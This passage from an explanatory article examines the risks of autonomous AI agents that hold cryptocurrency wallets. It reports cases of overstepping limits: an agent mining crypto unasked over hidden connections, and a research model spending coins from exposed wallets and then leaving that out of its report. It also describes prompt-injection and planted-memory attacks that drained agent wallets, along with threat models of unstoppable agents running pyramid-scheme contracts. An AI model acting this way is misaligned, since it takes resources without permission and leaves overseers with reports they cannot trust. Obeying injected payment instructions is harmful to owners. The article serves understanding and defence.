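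Armstrong's forecast gives no date, and Chae's account doesn't make clear whether Armstrong meant the number of payments or their value. The number could rise very quickly. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had bought from the same seller about three times a second for 52 days, making 13.2 million purchases at roughly 0.7 cents each. A forecast about value would be much harder to meet. Roberts notes that Visa alone processes $14.5 trillion a year. At that rate, Visa handles Keyrock's figure of $73 million in less than three minutes.

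## What can go wrong when an autonomous agent holds money?

The main danger so far is that someone tricks an agent into paying the wrong person, or the agent does so by mistake, and nobody can reverse the payment. Single incidents have involved up to several hundred thousand dollars' worth of crypto. A thief can also steal the wallet's private key. After a loss, it may be unclear who has to cover it. Some researchers fear agents that earn their own money and that nobody can stop, though this is still mostly conjecture. Coinbase's safeguards limit what a deceived agent can lose but do much less to prevent the deception.

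### Deception and mistakes

A language model reads its owner's instructions and everything else, such as web pages and social media posts, as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to make an agent act against its owner's wishes by putting text where the agent will read it, and the model may treat that text as an instruction. An ordinary chatbot might then give a strange answer, but an agent with a wallet can send the attacker money.

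An autonomous agent can give money away just because someone asks for it. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested an agent built with ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for crypto agents. They gave it a wallet and the job of answering replies on X. One reply asked for a thousandth of an ether, and the agent sent it, first on a test network and then on Ethereum itself with real money.

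Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, offered a prize for doing much the same thing. Players paid to send messages to an agent guarding a pot of crypto. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports that 195 people sent 482 messages and that the price of a message rose to $444.36 by the end. The winner misrepresented the purpose of the model's payment function, and the model paid out the pot as if it were accepting a deposit. Willison puts the prize at about $45,000, and The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) gives a slightly higher figure.

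The agent lost all its money even though it rejected 481 of 482 messages. This wasn't theft, since the players knew the rules, and they could read the agent's instructions and code, which an attacker often can't.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, on 18 March 2025. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), it sent the money after two "malicious replies", but its maintainer blamed a break-in to its control panel and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, also describes unauthorised access. If that is right, the attacker gave orders through the operator's own controls, so even a model that could not be tricked on social media might have sent the money.

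In May 2026, a thief tricked one AI program into telling another to send money. Bankr, a service that makes crypto trades on request, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes how the attacker gave Grok's wallet a digital membership pass that unlocked transfers, then used a coded message to make Grok issue a payment instruction. Bankr's agent carried out the instruction and sent the attacker three billion DRB, a crypto token.

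OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the stolen crypto at $200,000 and says the injected prompt was in Morse code. Other estimates are as low as $150,000. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers lost that rule when they rewrote the software. About 80% of the money was returned, though a group from the DRB community said the attacker offered to return it only after they had identified him.

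An agent can also lose money without an attacker. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in crypto and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a joke crypto token in the agent's name and gave it some, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. When an X user asked for 4 SOL (another cryptocurrency), supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent all of its joke tokens, about 5% of the total supply.

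Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the transfer at about $442,000, while ForkLog's figure is $250,000. The recipient sold part of it for about $40,000, so the paper value probably overstates the loss. Observers suspected a misplaced decimal point or a similar interface error. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead attributes the transfer to a crash that wiped the agent's record of what it already owned, so it mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase.

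#### How often do attacks succeed?

Incidents show that attacks can work, but not how often, because failed attempts rarely make the news. Patlan and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed, using 564 attacks on 135 multi-step crypto tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order. They compared ordinary prompt injection with planted memories, which are false records of what the agent has done or been told.

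The ElizaOS experiment shows how a planted memory works. The agent kept its conversations from different platforms in a shared store. An attacker on the chat service Discord sent it a message that contained a made-up history and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When somebody else later asked the agent on X to transfer ether, it sent the ether to the attacker.

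The strongest of the four models in the main test resisted almost all ordinary injections, but planted memories still succeeded against it 55.1% of the time. Telling the models to distrust retrieved text, or to ask the user before paying, helped much more against ordinary injections than against planted memories. A model can reasonably distrust a stranger's post, but it needs to rely on its own records to do its job.

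The 55.1% applies only once a false memory is in place, because the researchers put the memories directly into the models' input. Planting one may be difficult, so the figure is not the chance that an attacker will rob a given agent. The models are also old, with the newest dating from early 2025, and stronger models did better against both kinds of attack. Extra training may also help. It cut the success rate of planted memories on a smaller model from 85.1% to 1.7%, although only on single-step tasks.

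Newer agents still have this problem. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, one by poisoning an agent's memory.

### Stolen keys

A thief who copies a private key can empty the wallet from any computer without fooling the agent. Erik Reppel of Coinbase has warned about keys left on disk. If a developer saves the key in a file on the computer where the agent runs, malicious software could find it, or an attacker might trick the agent into revealing it. A spending limit in the agent's code would not help, because the thief could sign payments without running that code.

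Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* says that the company keeps the wallet's keys away from the agent by storing them in an enclave, an isolated part of its computer systems. The user signs in with a code sent by email, according to Base's documentation, so the wallet's security also depends on the email account. If the agent can read that inbox, anyone who tricks the agent may be able to get the code.

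Isolating the key does not stop someone from tricking the agent into sending money. ElizaOS also hid its keys from the language model, and the agent still gave away ether when a stranger asked for it.

### Who is answerable?

A misdirected payment can be harder to trace to a responsible party when an agent makes it than when an employee does, because the payment may come from an address with no name attached and several companies may have supplied parts of the system. After the Grok theft, Bankr said that it did not hold the wallet's keys and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. But Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Bankr had created it automatically, so a company could control a wallet that none of its staff was looking after.

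Truth Terminal, the agent that promoted the GOAT token in 2024, raises the same question with much more money. The investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to support it, with no conditions, and its portfolio had reached $37.5 million by December 2024, according to Patlan and colleagues. In practice, whoever has the private key controls such money, though people often describe it as the agent's own. That person can decide whether to make the payments the agent requests, and can't be identified from the public ledger, which shows only the balance.

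The law does not treat a program as a person who can own money or be sued, but people and companies can still be responsible for what it does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' automated agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

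A business that lets an agent buy things can't count on blaming the agent. It is less clear how the owner, the wallet company and the model's developer should share a loss when a stranger deceives the agent. For now, the owner bears much of the risk. Daodu (2026) makes this point about Coinbase's product in *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account*, and notes that the company advises customers to give an agent a separate portfolio with limited funds.

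Identity checks help only at certain points. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain that regulators concentrate on exchanges, where people turn crypto into ordinary money, and on companies that hold customers' keys. Coinbase customers must pass identity checks, but anyone can generate a key at home and give it to an agent. If that agent pays only others who accept crypto, its money may never pass through a company that has to ask whose it is. Investigators also can't easily tell from the ledger whether they are looking for a person or a program.

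### Could an agent keep itself running?

In September 2024 ChainCatcher's columnist saw Armstrong's announcement as a step towards agents that support themselves, and looked forward to them. Such an agent would increase its starting money by trading and lending, then build its own online applications. It could "live in a closed loop" on the internet.

Marino and Juels think the same independence could make a harmful agent very hard to stop. They are particularly concerned about smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold crypto and pay it out automatically. In their main hypothetical example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it chooses, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Usually nobody can delete such a contract, so it could keep taking victims' money even after someone switched the agent off.

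They identify three new routes to harm:

- **Autonomy:** no bank stands between the agent and its money, so there may be nobody who can block or reverse what it does.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may be unable to trace a harmful contract to the agent that made it, or even notice that an agent is involved.
- **Automaticity:** a smart contract guarantees payment when its conditions are met, so people might work for an agent, or sell to it, without trusting it or knowing what it is.

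An agent with money could pay for computers to run more copies of itself. Money also makes many goals easier to reach, so an agent might try to acquire it even if its owner never asked it to.

Researchers have seen agents go after resources without permission. Mark Tyson reported for Tom's Hardware that ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers at Alibaba, began mining cryptocurrency (using computing power to earn new coins) during testing. Marino and Juels add that nobody had told the agent to mine and that it opened hidden network connections to do it.

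*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an incident on 26 June 2026, when an OpenAI research model working on a crypto trading app needed test coins to pay network fees. After failing to get any from the free services, it checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (words that give access to a wallet) were public, and spent coins from one of them. Its logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable, partly because the coins had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only three months later, in an audit.

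The sum was trivial, but the model took the money after recognizing that it might not have permission, and then didn't mention it. That combination is worrying in an agent that controls a wallet. However, it took the coins to finish a task that people had given it. Neither case involved an agent paying its own running costs or using money to avoid being shut down.

An agent would also struggle to support itself through the kind of trade Coinbase has promoted, because the typical x402 seller on Base earns too little to pay for much computing. Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde received far more than that in gifts from speculators, but such gifts depend on people finding the agent entertaining. Fraud might also pay well, which is the possibility that worries Marino and Juels.

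They acknowledge that blockchains are easier to control than their argument suggests. Exchanges can identify customers, investigators can use the public ledger, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins. An agent that holds USDC in a Coinbase wallet is therefore unlikely to be unstoppable, because two companies can cut it off. The argument applies much better to an agent that has its own key, holds ether or bitcoin and runs on a network of computers that no single company controls.

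Another objection is that people already run pyramid schemes on blockchains, so agents would only be committing old crimes. Marino and Juels reply that agents can work at a much larger scale and may cause harm that nobody intended. They recommend testing agents for such behaviour before giving them crypto, building off switches into their smart contracts, and using wallets that also require a human signature.

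### Coinbase's safeguards

Coinbase's Agentic Wallets let the owner cap how much an agent spends per transaction and per session. Suppose the session cap is $50 and the owner asks for a market report that should cost $3. A web page with hidden instructions sends the agent to a fake seller that charges $50. The payment is within the cap, so it goes through and the owner loses $50. The cap prevents further losses in that session, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying the wrong seller.

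If the false instructions are in the agent's memory, it could repeat the mistake in the next session. Ten such sessions would cost $500. A lower cap would reduce the damage, but it would also rule out more purchases an owner might want the agent to make. Armstrong's list includes plane tickets, and most of those would already exceed the current cap.

If a $50 spending limit is only an instruction to the model, an attacker may be able to persuade the model to ignore it. A limit that Coinbase's servers check before a payment goes through does not depend on the model's judgement. In November 2026 the company added limits of this kind to Coinbase for Agents, which connects AI assistants to customers' accounts, according to *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (Bulusu, 2026). Customers can also choose which financial products an agent may trade.

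Agentic Wallets also screen transactions and block those that look high-risk. This should help when the recipient's address is already linked to crime, but a thief can create a new address for each theft, and screening can't assess the quality of a seller's report.

The remaining safeguard is to ask the owner. Coinbase's products differ widely on this:

- Coinbase advertises Agentic Wallets with the words "Give your agents autonomy" and relies on caps and screening.
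- Coinbase for Agents leaves the choice to the customer, who can ask for a single recommendation or leave a strategy running, as Riley explains. Customers can preview orders and disconnect the agent at any time. Coinbase promised control over the limits but also presented freedom from constant oversight as an attraction. The agent can be confined to a separate portfolio, which BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Opens Crypto Trading to AI Agents Through New Tool* likens to a gift card.
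- Wallet MCP requires the user to approve trades, transfers and x402 payments, according to Basis Desk.

Human approval would probably have stopped the Lobstar Wilde transfer, since Pash would have seen that the amount was far too large. Approval is less reliable against a planted memory that changes only the recipient, because blockchain addresses are long strings that few people check closely. People who approve dozens of payments a day may also stop reading them.

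A person can't approve every payment when a program makes several tiny ones each second. Marino and Juels suggest asking for human approval only when a transaction looks unusual. The agent could then spend fractions of a cent by itself, but a thief could avoid review by keeping each payment small enough to look normal.
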